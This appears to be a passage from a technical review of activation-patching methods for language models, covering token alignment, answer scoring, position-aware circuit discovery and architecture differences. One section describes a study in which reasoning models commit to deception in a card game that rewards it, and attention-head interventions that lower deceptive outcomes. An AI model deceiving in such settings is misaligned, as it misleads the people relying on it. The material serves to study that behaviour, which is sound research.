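When a word is split into several tokens, no single vector represents it at first, so the early layers have to build one. Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to study this process in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They artificially split 8,933 English words that Llama 2-7B normally receives as single tokens, so that each intact word could serve as a reference. They scored each split by the cosine similarity between the last fragment's state and the intact word's state near the end of the network.

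This similarity predicted the model's output. In the highest-scoring fifth of splits, 78% led to the same top next-token prediction as the intact word, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The position of the boundary mattered as well as the number of fragments. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did after the intact word. After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

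Busigin and Pinter paired words that share their last fragment to see where the model assembles fragments into words. The model reconstructs "poor" well from "Po" + "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" + "or". Copying the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the final state towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, copying this one vector closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. The same patch closed only 6% on ordinary two-word sequences like "the cat" and "a cat", against 51% for split words on a comparable measure.

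For pairs that share their first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the fragment at the current position.

A patch between words that are split differently may therefore measure how the model combines tokens into a word instead of the property under study. In the Louvre example, the early attention output at "vre" carries a signal from "Lou". "Colosseum" is a single token, so there is no earlier piece of the word for the attention output to draw on. A strong effect from patching this output would not show that the attention block retrieves the landmark's location.

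The layers at risk depend on the word and the model. In Llama 2-7B, patching the residual stream at the last fragment closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Among twelve models, those with rotary encoding needed 1 to 5 layers to close that much of the gap, and those with learned position embeddings needed 5 to 10. BLOOM, which instead penalises attention to distant tokens, fell in between. Busigin and Pinter suggest that attention heads with direct access to relative positions can find the previous fragment in one step, but they did not test this explanation.

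Matching token counts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. "Poor" and "error" both had two tokens in this experiment, and the effect still came from assembling those tokens into a word. The safest choice is a single-token word in both prompts. If the words have to be longer, effects at their last token are easier to interpret in the layers after assembly.

### Filtering prompt pairs

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang of Zhang and Nanda) describes a detailed filter. Its main task uses five-word openings like "The pilot near the trees", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". The counterfactual switches the subject between singular and plural. The procedure below follows the paper's checks, generalised slightly for other tasks.

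1. Tokenise each whole prompt with the tokeniser of the model under study, including any start marker and chat template. Tokenising the words one by one can give a different result, because many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it.
2. Record where each word begins and ends in tokens, and require the same boundaries in both prompts.
3. Require equal total lengths and identical tokens outside the part that is meant to change.
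4. Add each answer to its prompt and tokenise the combined text. The prompt's own tokens must stay the same, with exactly one token added. If the prompt ends in a space, for example, the tokeniser may merge that space with the answer, which changes the prompt.
5. Check that the right answer and the chosen wrong answer are different tokens.
6. Save the token numbers and boundaries, and check them again just before patching.

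Checking only the total length misses some misaligned prompt pairs. Suppose "giraffe" takes two tokens and every other word takes one. "The giraffe near the dog" and "The dog near the giraffe" both have six tokens, but "near" is the fourth token in the first and the third in the second.

Token alignment was particularly important for Zhang and colleagues because they patched every position except the first and last. They were studying sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Different fitting methods can give different weights for the same activation, so they tested whether patches built from those weights have the same effect once their strengths match. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, a reference patch switched the model's answer 175 times. When they rescaled an alternative patch to the same total vector length, it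 failed to switch the answer in 11 of those cases and switched it in one case where the reference patch had not. When they instead rescaled it to change the output distribution by the same amount, the model's decision matched the one under the reference patch on every input.

One comparison in Gemma-2-9B began with 1,984 sentence pairs. Only 337 remained after checks that the tokens aligned, that the model answered both prompts correctly, and that the autoencoder reproduced the model's activations well enough. The last stage kept 252 of 320 pairs, but it tested how the model behaved with the alternative weights and did not check tokens.

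Figures for token alignment alone are available for two other models. In Gemma-2-2B, 120 of 128 inputs passed (94%), and in Llama-3.1-8B, 600 of 768 did (78%). The word lists differed, so the difference in pass rates may not come from the tokenisers. Of the 300 aligned pairs in Llama, 98 passed the next check, which tested the model's unpatched behaviour. For short sentences with ordinary nouns, token alignment is not necessarily the requirement that excludes the most examples.

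Unfamiliar words are harder to match. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, studied how models infer what a drug does from parts of its name. "Dimicillin" does not exist, but models often treated fictitious names of this kind as real drugs of the class that the affix suggests, here "-cillin" antibiotics. The experiment uses four versions of each name:

- the real name, such as "ampicillin",
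- an invented stem with the real affix, such as "dimicillin",
- the real stem with an invented affix,
- an invented stem and affix, such as "dimiglimto".

Mo and colleagues kept a set only if its four names had the same number of tokens and its four full prompts did too. They also required the real name to raise the probability of the target answer by more than 0.1 over the fully invented name. This left 168 sets, covering 56 of the study's 653 affixes. It is unclear how many sets each requirement removed. By a similar criterion, OLMo-3-7B showed no reliable signal for 384 of the 653 drugs on multiple-choice questions, so the token-count requirement probably did not cause all of the loss.

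They then copied states from prompts with a real affix into prompts with fully invented names. In OLMo-3, this had strong effects at the last token of the name, roughly in layers 2 to 10, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Restoring a real stem instead had much weaker effects. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. However, a different tokeniser may well leave a different set of names, which complicates comparisons between models.

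The early effects overlap with the layers in which models assemble split words. In Meditron3, a medical model built on Qwen2.5, the peak change in probability was 0.004 at the first token of the name, 0.086 at the second-to-last and 0.176 at the last. The two largest peaks were in layers 3 and 4. The affix often comes at the end of the name, so we would expect some of this increase anyway. But the effects may partly reflect the model assembling the name, so they are weak evidence that those layers store pharmacological knowledge. Mo and colleagues also trained a single direction at the last token of the name to control whether OLMo-3 accepts the drug as real. It worked best in layers 7 to 10, which gives some independent support for the early-to-middle location.

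Equal token counts also do not ensure that the token boundary falls between the stem and the affix in all four names. Mo and colleagues tested whether a model's reliance on a drug name's affix correlated with how the tokeniser split the name, and found no significant correlation in three models on two tasks. This makes a tokenisation artefact less likely in the behavioural results, but the test does not directly cover the patching results.

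### Answers of more than one token

The logit difference compares two single tokens, but a one-word answer can have several forms, since "Yes", "yes" and the same words with a leading space may all be different tokens. Mo and colleagues took the highest logit among the common variants of each answer. When an answer spans several tokens, a researcher has to decide how to score it.

The simplest option is to score only the first token, but this fails if both answers start with the same token. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) asked vision-language models to read the height of a bar, and made counterfactual charts in which the bar was one axis tick taller or shorter. If the tokeniser splits numbers into digits, 20 and 25 have the same first token, so their first-token logit difference is zero whatever the patch does.

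Niu and colleagues therefore scored the whole answer. They ran the model on the prompt followed by the answer, a technique called teacher forcing, and added up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input and $a_{<t}$ are the answer tokens before token $t$. The difference between the scores of the two answers takes the place of the logit difference in the normalised patching effect. For single-token answers the two measures are identical, because the denominator of the softmax cancels. For 20 and 25, the terms for the "2" cancel and the difference compares "0" with "5" after "2". (The study also changed the names in some prompts, and used only replacements with the same token counts and positions.)

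Adding up log probabilities penalises longer answers, because each further token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens can overcorrect and reverse the ranking. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.1, and another has two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The summed scores are −2.30 and −2.41, so the shorter answer is slightly more likely. The averages are −2.30 and −1.20, so the longer answer scores much higher.

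In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) found a case in which averaging created an association. Velmurugan told a model that it loves a certain number and measured the effect on its favourite animal, then did the reverse. For each animal, Velmurugan correlated the two sets of scores across numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, where numbers of up to three digits are single tokens, the average correlation was 0.11. In Qwen3 models, which split such numbers into several tokens, the result depended on the scoring method.

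| Numbers included | Scoring method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits | First token only | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Three digits | Sum over all tokens | −0.050 | −0.048 |
| One to three digits | Sum over all tokens | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| One to three digits | Average per token | 0.097 | 0.233 |
| One to three digits | Average per token, standardised within each length | −0.049 | −0.032 |

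The positive correlations of 0.097 and 0.233 appear only when numbers of different lengths are pooled and their scores averaged. Velmurugan explains this with the law of total covariance. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two scores and $w$ is the number of digits, then

$$\text{Cov}(X, Y) = \mathbb{E}_w[\text{Cov}(X, Y \mid w)] + \text{Cov}_w(\mathbb{E}[X \mid w],\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid w])$$

The first term describes the relationship among numbers of the same length, and the second comes from differences between the groups' averages. Here the whole positive result came from the second term. However, we can't attribute the missing association in Qwen to the tokeniser, because the Llama and Qwen models differ in many other ways.

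The same confound could affect a patching study if, for example, rarer answers are also longer. Researchers can prevent it by using answers of one length or reporting each length separately. Velmurugan's own patching experiment used 256 three-digit numbers that are all single tokens in Llama. Since the number appears three times in the prompt, a number one token longer would have moved the final position by three tokens. When the final position's state was copied halfway through the layers, the animal scores followed the source prompt strongly in the 70-billion-parameter model (a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 means following it fully) but hardly at all in the 8-billion-parameter model (0.04).

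### What the filters leave out

Requiring single-token words favours frequent words, which tend to be short. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method excludes rare words, technical terms and proper names that have no single-token form, even though word assembly arguably matters most for those. Length filters can also exclude whole types of change. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, limits its patching to replaced words and to misspellings that leave the token count unchanged. Its patching results do not cover deletions or inserted distractors, because these change the count.

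This bias could change the conclusions if the model handles common and rare words differently. Mo and colleagues provide some evidence that it may. In multiple-choice questions, OLMo-3 relied more on the affix when a drug's name was rarer in the training data (a correlation of −0.21 with frequency) and more on the full name when it was more common (0.17). These correlations are weak, but a filter that mostly kept well-known drugs would tend to understate the role of affixes. In Makou and colleagues' experiments on copying, however, circuits found with rare and common tokens shared a core that accounted for nearly all of their performance.

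Researchers seldom compare the words they kept with those they dropped, although this would take little effort. They can report how many pairs remain after each check, along with the frequency and length of the kept and dropped words. Fixing the word list before looking at how it tokenises, as Zhang and colleagues did for a second task on gendered pronouns, also prevents researchers from favouring convenient words. Where enough material remains, a more informative test is to repeat the experiment with two- and three-token words whose boundaries match. If the effect appears only with single-token words, the claim should be limited to them.

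## Aligning prompts that cannot be matched

The checks in the previous section discard every pair of prompts whose tokens do not line up. This works for short sentences with interchangeable nouns, but not for studying a whole sentence of a model's reasoning or the effect of an added instruction, which always makes the prompt longer.

Differences in prompt length cause two problems. Within a pair, some positions in one prompt have no counterpart in the other, so copying by position number can pair unrelated tokens. Across pairs, a researcher can't average results by position, because position 7 may hold a name in one pair and a verb in the next. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives each counterfactual the same token length as its original, which solves the problem within pairs but not across them.

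| Option | What the researcher does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared roles | Patches only positions that every prompt has, such as the final token | The effect under study passes through those positions |
| Labelled spans | Labels each stretch of tokens and combines the effects within it | Tokens with the same label do the same job in every prompt |
| Extension | Lengthens the shorter text until it covers the longer one | The added tokens are suitable partners for the tokens they replace |
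| Averaging | Applies one average activation at every position | The order and number of tokens do not matter |

Extension and averaging address the problem within a pair, labelled spans address it across pairs, and shared roles can help with both.

### Patching only shared roles

Every prompt has a final token, so a researcher can copy the hidden state at the final token of "The Louvre, which is very large, is in" into "The Colosseum is in" without aligning the other tokens. Repeating this at each layer shows where the location has reached the word "in", but not how the model processed the landmark. A null result in the early layers is uninformative, because the attention heads that bring the location to "in" may be in later layers.

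Some datasets have more shared roles. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues chose five single-token roles by hand: the indirect object, the first and second mentions of the subject, the token after the first mention, and the final token. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues note in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) that these five were enough to build a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour. Few natural texts have such a convenient structure.

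### Why adding up over positions misleads

An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches a later component's input. GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on an average indirect object prompt if the same connection counts separately at each position. Patching them one at a time would be very slow, so researchers often use edge attribution patching, which estimates each effect from a gradient:

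$$g(e) = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x)$$

Here $e$ is the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt $x$, and $z_u^*$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. The gradient $\nabla_v M$ describes how the metric $M$, usually a logit difference, responds to small changes in the input of $v$. If the output of $u$ changes by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.3), the estimated effect is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. (The estimate is linear, so it can be wrong where the model responds nonlinearly.)

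Automatic methods often add up an edge's scores over all positions before deciding whether the edge belongs in the circuit. Haklay and colleagues identify two errors this causes. The scores below are invented.

| Edge | Scores by position | Sum | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100, −95 | 5 | 100 |
| B | +10, +10 | 20 | 10 |
| C | +8 at each of 12 positions | 96 | 8 |
| D | +90 at one position | 90 | 90 |

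Edge A has the largest effect at any single position, but it ranks last because its scores cancel across positions. Cancellation like this makes the method miss important edges. Edge C ranks first because it has a small effect at many positions, which puts it ahead of edge D, which has a large effect at one. Haklay and colleagues call this overestimation. Summing absolute values would fix A's ranking but still leave C ahead of D.

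The sum of 5 estimates the effect of replacing edge A at every position at once, but it doesn't show where the model uses the edge.

Haklay and colleagues measured cancellation in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification by ranking the edges twice, once taking absolute values before summing scores over positions and once after. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings. As a control, they ranked edges by the same method on different subsets of the data, and 3.9% differed. They measured overestimation by comparing the ranking by the sum of absolute scores with the ranking by the largest absolute score at any position. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.5% differed, against 3.6% in the control. Among the top 10%, the figures were still 12.1% for cancellation and 12.4% for overestimation, with controls of 2.3% and 2.2%. The way scores are combined across positions therefore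 affects which edges rank highest, but these comparisons don't test which ranking gives the better circuit.

### Position-aware edge attribution patching

The formula above applies when $u$ and $v$ are at the same position. Attention also moves information between positions, so Haklay and colleagues add edges for that, and call the method position-aware edge attribution patching. With $t$ as the position where a head writes its output, that output is

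$$z_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj} v_j, \qquad A_{tj} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q_t$ is the query at position $t$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and $W_O$ maps the result into the residual stream. Three edges connect an earlier position $t'$ to position $t$, and each has its own counterfactual output $z_t^*$:

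- For the value edge, replace $v_{t'}$ with its counterfactual value $v_{t'}^*$ and keep the attention weights.
- For the key edge, replace $k_{t'}$ with $k_{t'}^*$ and recompute the softmax.
- For the query edge, replace $q_t$ with $q_t^*$ only in its product with $k_{t'}$, and recompute the softmax.

The score of each edge is then

$$g(e) = (z_t^* - z_t)^\top \nabla_{z_t} M(x)$$

Suppose a head attends equally to two positions whose values are the scalars 4 and 0, and $W_O$ is 1. The output is 2. Changing the first value to 2 lowers the output to 1, and so does changing the first key so that its attention weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the gradient is 3, both edges score −3, but the value edge changes what the head copies and the key edge changes how much it attends to the first position. Because the softmax is recomputed exactly, only the step from the head's output to the metric relies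 on the linear estimate.

A greedy procedure builds a circuit from the scores, starting from the logits at the final position. At each step, it adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit. When the circuit reaches the chosen size, the procedure removes any part with no path back to the token embeddings.

### Mapping spans to one abstract position

Scores for separate positions are easy to average if all prompts come from one template with fixed token counts. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover each prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" might be labelled "Subject". In another prompt, "Black Plague" gets the same label, although it has more tokens.

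The schema defines an abstract graph with one position per span. An edge between two abstract positions stands for all the edges between tokens in the two spans. Its score is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in prompt $x$ that correspond to $e$. Suppose an edge from the subject to the final token scores 6 in the "war" prompt, and the matching edges from "Black" and "Plague" score 5 and 3. The sums are 6 and 8, so the abstract edge scores 7. To test the finished circuit, the method translates each abstract edge back into all its token-level edges and replaces the activations on every edge outside the circuit.

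A schema does not align a prompt with its counterfactual. The score subtracts $z_u$ from $z_u^*$ at one position, so the two prompts need matching tokens, or the researcher needs another replacement value. For pronoun resolution, Haklay and colleagues used activations averaged over 16 examples as the replacement value.

Researchers can write schemas by hand or have a language model write them. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose spans from 15 sample prompts and then label the whole dataset. In one version, they also marked the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive, by a gradient measure. A human annotator agreed with 81.5% to 100% of the labels, depending on the task. But repeated runs varied a lot. On one dataset, the share of prompts with a usable labelling ranged from 48% to 92% over three runs. The main results come from the best run of each kind.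 Newer models would probably be more reliable.

### Circuit size and faithfulness

Haklay and colleagues judged circuits mainly by hard faithfulness, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives the same top token as the full model. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. On every task and model tested, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-blind ones. On prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", they report similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They plot these results as curves and give no summary figures.

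Part of the reduction in circuit size follows from the definition, because a position-blind circuit that needs an edge at one position must include it at every position. The result is still nontrivial because the smaller circuit has to reproduce the model's answers.

| Task | Model | How the schemas compared |
|---|---|---|
| Later year | GPT-2 small | With sensitivity marks, Claude's schema matched the human one. Without them it was worse for small circuits and better for large ones. |
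| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Claude's schemas came close to the human one. |
| Indirect object | Llama-3-8B | Claude's schemas did slightly better in the main run, but repeated runs showed no clear difference. |
| Biased pronoun resolution | Llama-3-8B | With sensitivity marks, Claude's schema was comparable to the human one. |

The last task uses sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", and includes only cases where the model wrongly resolves "she" to the nurse. Small circuits often gave the correct answer, "doctor", and the bias appeared only as the circuits grew. A researcher who stopped at a small circuit would have explained behaviour that the full model does not show on these prompts.

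### What a shared label cannot guarantee

A researcher or a language model writes a schema by grouping tokens that appear to have something in common, but the model under study may process those tokens differently. In the task with years, Claude's schema without sensitivity marks put all four digits of the starting year in one span. The human schema separated the first two digits from the last two, which makes sense because only the last two determine which answers are valid. The label "starting year" is accurate for all four digits but doesn't distinguish the two pairs.

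The same label can also hide differences between prompts, such as those Wu and colleagues found between templates. In one case, a circuit from one prompt encouraged plural verbs, but when they patched it in another prompt, the model favoured singular verbs. Both prompts could have had the same labels for subject and verb.

Combining scores within a span can bring back the errors that position-aware scoring was meant to remove. If the edges from "Black" and "Plague" score 5 and −5, their sum is 0, just as if neither mattered. Longer spans also contribute more terms, so many small effects can again outrank one large one. For example, there are 12 pairs of positions between a span of three tokens and a later span of four. The tokens in a span are also not interchangeable, because "Plague" can attend to "Black" but not the reverse. Giving the last token of a long name its own span would avoid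 some of these problems.

Every prompt must also contain the spans in the same order, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyse "Mary and John" prompts separately from "John and Mary" prompts when Mary is the indirect object. A single schema for both would have to put the two names in one span, which would mix their signals.

Looking at the token-level scores before combining them, and comparing prompts with short and long spans, would therefore be useful. Testing a circuit from one group on the other would also help, but only if the test keeps positions separate. Makou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study of rare and common tokens. When they transferred a circuit between the two, they kept each edge in the circuit at every position, so the transfer would look too successful if rare and common tokens used the same edge at different positions. In a further check, the frequency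 groups differed in where they used edges only slightly more than independent samples did. The conclusion that the circuits share a mechanism therefore probably holds, though the amount of sharing may be somewhat overstated.

### Extending a sentence to patch all of it

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, study the point in a model's written reasoning where a deceptive outcome becomes likely. They placed four reasoning models in five settings that reward deception, such as a card game in which players lay cards face down and announce the cards' rank. They cut the reasoning off after selected sentences, sampled 50 continuations from each point, and calculated the share that ended in deception. They counted a sentence as a commitment to deception if it raised that share by more than 30 percentage points.

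They then tested which attention heads support the commitment. They kept the text before the commitment sentence and sampled an honest continuation of it. If the honest sentence was shorter than the deceptive one, they added more honest sentences until the honest text was long enough. They then copied the selected heads' outputs from each honest token to the deceptive token at the same position.

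Both continuations follow the same text, so each pair of tokens has the same position number and the same distance to everything before the sentence. This is an advantage over pairing two unrelated prompts. But the words do not correspond, as an invented example with one token per word shows.

| Position in the continuation | Deceptive sentence | Honest text, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | Playing |
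| 2 | will | none |
| 3 | claim | is |
| 4 | both | safer |
| 5 | are | . |
| 6 | fives | I |

The patch gives "claim" the head outputs from "is", where the model was about to write "safer", and gives "fives" the outputs from the first word of the next sentence. The experiment measures how far the patch lowers the geometric mean probability of the tokens in the deceptive sentence. Outputs suited to predicting other words would lower this probability even if they had nothing to do with honesty.

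The study's controls suggest how large this effect is. In one control, Merrill and Srivastava patched the same heads with activations averaged over ten deceptive sentences from unrelated reasoning. The figures are percentage reductions in the deceptive sentence's token probability in the card game.

| Model | Honest source | Unrelated deceptive source | Honest source, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
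| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 32.5 | 10.4 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 53.2 | 34.3 | 13.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 45.5 | 34.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.4 | 67.1 | 27.9 |

Deceptive activations also made the deceptive sentence less likely, with 56% to 89% of the effect of honest ones. Merrill and Srivastava attribute this to the mismatch in content, and note that a metric based on one exact sentence favours that sentence's own activations. They interpret the remaining gap of 8 to 25 percentage points as evidence that honest information matters. The gap was larger for the two Qwen models, at 34 and 28 points, when the same heads were tested in other settings, which supports their interpretation.

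Still, the two sources differ in more than honesty. The honest activations come from a single continuation of the same text, while the deceptive ones are averages over unrelated texts. A closer comparison would take a second deceptive continuation of the same text, worded differently, and copy its activations token by token. None of the study's four controls does this. Until someone runs that comparison, the large reductions are better evidence that these heads affect the sentence than that they carry a decision to deceive.

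### Averaging over positions

Merrill and Srivastava also ran an experiment that did not require pairing words. For each selected head, they averaged its outputs separately over the tokens of honest sentences and the tokens of deceptive sentences. They subtracted the deceptive average from the honest one and added twice this difference to the head's output while R1-Distill Qwen-7B generated its next 50 tokens. The share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average, and it fell in all five settings.

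This experiment supports the claim about deception more directly because it counts deceptive outcomes instead of scoring one exact sentence. However, the effect is modest, and the experiment covers only one model and ten starting points per setting. It also uses a different kind of intervention, which adds a direction and leaves the rest of the head's output in place.

Averaging discards word order and any information that only some tokens carry. If a head outputs (2, 0) at one token and (0, 2) at the next, the average is (1, 1), which the head did not output at either token. Replacing the output at every position with that average could put the model in a state it does not normally reach. An average can show that a general difference between two kinds of sentence matters, but not which token the difference comes from.

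### Runs with and without a preamble

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compare how 17 models process a question with and without a system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a user's message. They report that instructions to adopt a persona change the internal states in about half of all layers, while safety instructions do so in only 7.3%. Their measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment:

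$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the states at one layer in the two runs, with one row per token and each column shifted to mean zero. $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The product $Y^\top X$ pairs their rows in order, so they must have the same number of rows. A run with a system prompt has more tokens than one without, so the researcher has to choose which rows to keep.

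Usama and Chang do not specify this choice. They also do not specify which positions they pair when they patch states from the run without a system prompt into the run with one. Suppose the system prompt has 14 tokens and the question has 20, ignoring any formatting tokens. At least three pairings are possible:

- By position number, the first 14 states of the question overwrite the system prompt, and the next six overwrite the wrong words of the question.
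- By matching the question's tokens, each word receives its own state from the other run. The system prompt's states remain, so later layers can still draw on them.
- At the final token only, everything before it stays as it was.

The choice affects what the patching results mean. For each model, the experiment replaced the states in the five layers that the system prompts had changed most and, separately, in the five layers they had changed least. It then measured the fraction of output lines that looked like code on ten programming questions. Patching the most-changed layers had the larger effect in 16 of 17 models. In the three largest models, the difference in this fraction was above 0.42 for the most-changed layers and below 0.03 for the least-changed layers.

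Those small effects make a gross misalignment unlikely, at least in the large models, because overwriting words with unrelated ones should disrupt the output at almost any layer. Misalignment also can't easily explain why safety instructions had so little effect, since they were slightly longer on average than the persona instructions (15.0 tokens against 13.8). But if the pairing was sound, the test was also easy to pass, because patching a layer where the two runs barely differ should change little, whatever that layer does.

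Usama and Chang also do not say whether they patched only while the model processed the prompt or also while it generated its answer. This matters because once the two runs produce different words, their new tokens no longer correspond. Their released code may show which positions they paired and when they patched, but a paper that patches prompts of unequal length should state both.

A simpler design is to replace the system prompt with a neutral one of the same token length instead of removing it, so that every token of the question keeps its position. The experiment then compares one instruction with another, so it does not show what happens without any. Some chat templates insert a default system prompt when the researcher leaves it out. Printing the full prompt shows whether this has happened.

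## Choosing components and layers in different architectures

After matching two prompts token by token, the researcher must choose which component to overwrite and in which layers. Interpretability software uses the same names for these locations in every model, such as "attention output, layer 10", but the effect of a patch there depends on how the model connects its components and how much it has computed by layer 10.

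### Sequential and parallel blocks

GPT-2 and Llama run a layer's attention block first and its MLP second. If $x_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ and LN is normalisation, then

$$u_l = x_l + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x_l)), \qquad x_{l+1} = u_l + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(u_l))$$

so the MLP reads what the attention block has just written. Pythia models run the two blocks in parallel, and Makou and colleagues give the formula as

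$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x_l)) + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x_l))$$

GPT-J has the same layout. So does PaLM, according to *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023), which also cites a finding that parallel blocks train 15% faster.

In Llama, which uses sequential blocks, the effect of an attention patch includes any resulting change in the same layer's MLP output. In Pythia, which uses parallel blocks, the first MLP that the patch can affect is one layer later. As an invented example without normalisation, suppose the stream is the single number 1, attention adds 0 in the target run, and the MLP outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 2. If a patch raises the attention output to 2, the MLP in a sequential block receives 3 and adds 1, so the layer's result rises from 1 to 4. In a parallel block, the MLP still receives 1 and adds nothing, so the result rises only to 3.

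Whether attention and the MLP run in sequence or in parallel also affects how many layers a process needs. Busigin and Pinter found that attention in Llama 2-7B brings in information about a word's earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the current fragment. A parallel model would need at least one more layer for the same two steps.

The state $u_l$, between the attention and MLP blocks, does not exist in a parallel model, so a patch to it has no counterpart there. A circuit for a parallel model also can't contain an edge from an attention head to the MLP of the same layer. GPT-2 small has 144 such edges (12 heads in each of 12 layers). Makou and colleagues used a circuit library with a setting for parallel blocks, because software that assumes the sequential layout would include edges that Pythia does not have.

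Even the design of the MLP can change which component has the larger effect when patched. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares small transformers on an addition task using four types of MLP: ordinary, gated, and a mixture-of-experts version of each. It patches one component at one output position and counts how often the predicted token changes. Patching attention changed the token more often than patching the MLP in most cases, but at the hundreds digit, the MLP had the larger effect in every design except the ungated mixture of experts. Because these are toy models, the results show that the relative effects of attention and MLPs can shift, but not how much they shift in large models.

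### Shared keys and values

In the original form of attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, lists 8 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer for Gemma 2-2B. The paper also lists 32 and 8 for Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, so four query heads share each set of keys and values in those models.

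When attention heads in a group share keys and values, patching a key or value changes every head in the group. Suppose a patch lowers a shared value at one position from 4 to 2. If head A gives that position an attention weight of 0.5 and head B gives it 0.25, their outputs fall by 1 and 0.5. A researcher who attributes the total drop of 1.5 to head A overstates its effect by 50%.

TransformerLens can hide this sharing because it copies the key and value weights for each query head, so that head numbers work the same way in every model. A researcher can then change the key for one query head and leave the other three in its group with the old key, which the actual model could not do on any prompt. The experiment may still be useful for studying one path through the model, but it does not measure the effect of changing the shared key.

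Wessel avoided the problem by patching the output of each query head before the model maps it into the residual stream. Every query head has its own output, even if it shares keys and values with other heads. Wessel tested whether models use the same heads after one example of an abstract pattern as after ten. In one such pattern, "ABA", the third token repeats the first. Copying the outputs of selected heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised Gemma's accuracy on this pattern from 17% to 88%. Copying the outputs of the same number of other heads did not help (9%).

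The two prompts had different lengths, so Wessel paired positions by their role in the pattern. Head outputs suit this design because they are weighted sums of value vectors, which rotary encoding does not rotate. But a changed output does not show whether the head attended to a different position or copied different content from the same one. Patching a head's query or attention weights can distinguish these cases, since both belong to a single head. A value patch should cover the whole group of heads that share the values, and the results should be reported for that group.

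### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Its output is

$$y = \sum_{e \in T(x)} g_e(x)\, E_e(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $g_e(x)$ is its weight. "Patching the MLP" can then mean several things.

| What the researcher replaces | Which experts run in this layer | What each expert reads |
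|---|---|---|
| The vector entering the layer's experts and router | May change | Changes |
| The router's scores | May change | Stays the same |
| One expert's contribution | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The whole output $y$ | No longer matters | No longer matters |

*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) changes the router's scores but keeps the experts' input the same, so any change in the layer's output comes from the choice of experts. But copying scores from another prompt does not always change that choice. In *RouteVerify* (2026), swapping scores between examples selected different experts in 49 of 64 cases for GPT-OSS, 63 for Gemma and 61 for Nano. In the other 15 GPT-OSS cases, the same experts ran, possibly with different weights, so a null result there would not show that the choice of experts is unimportant.

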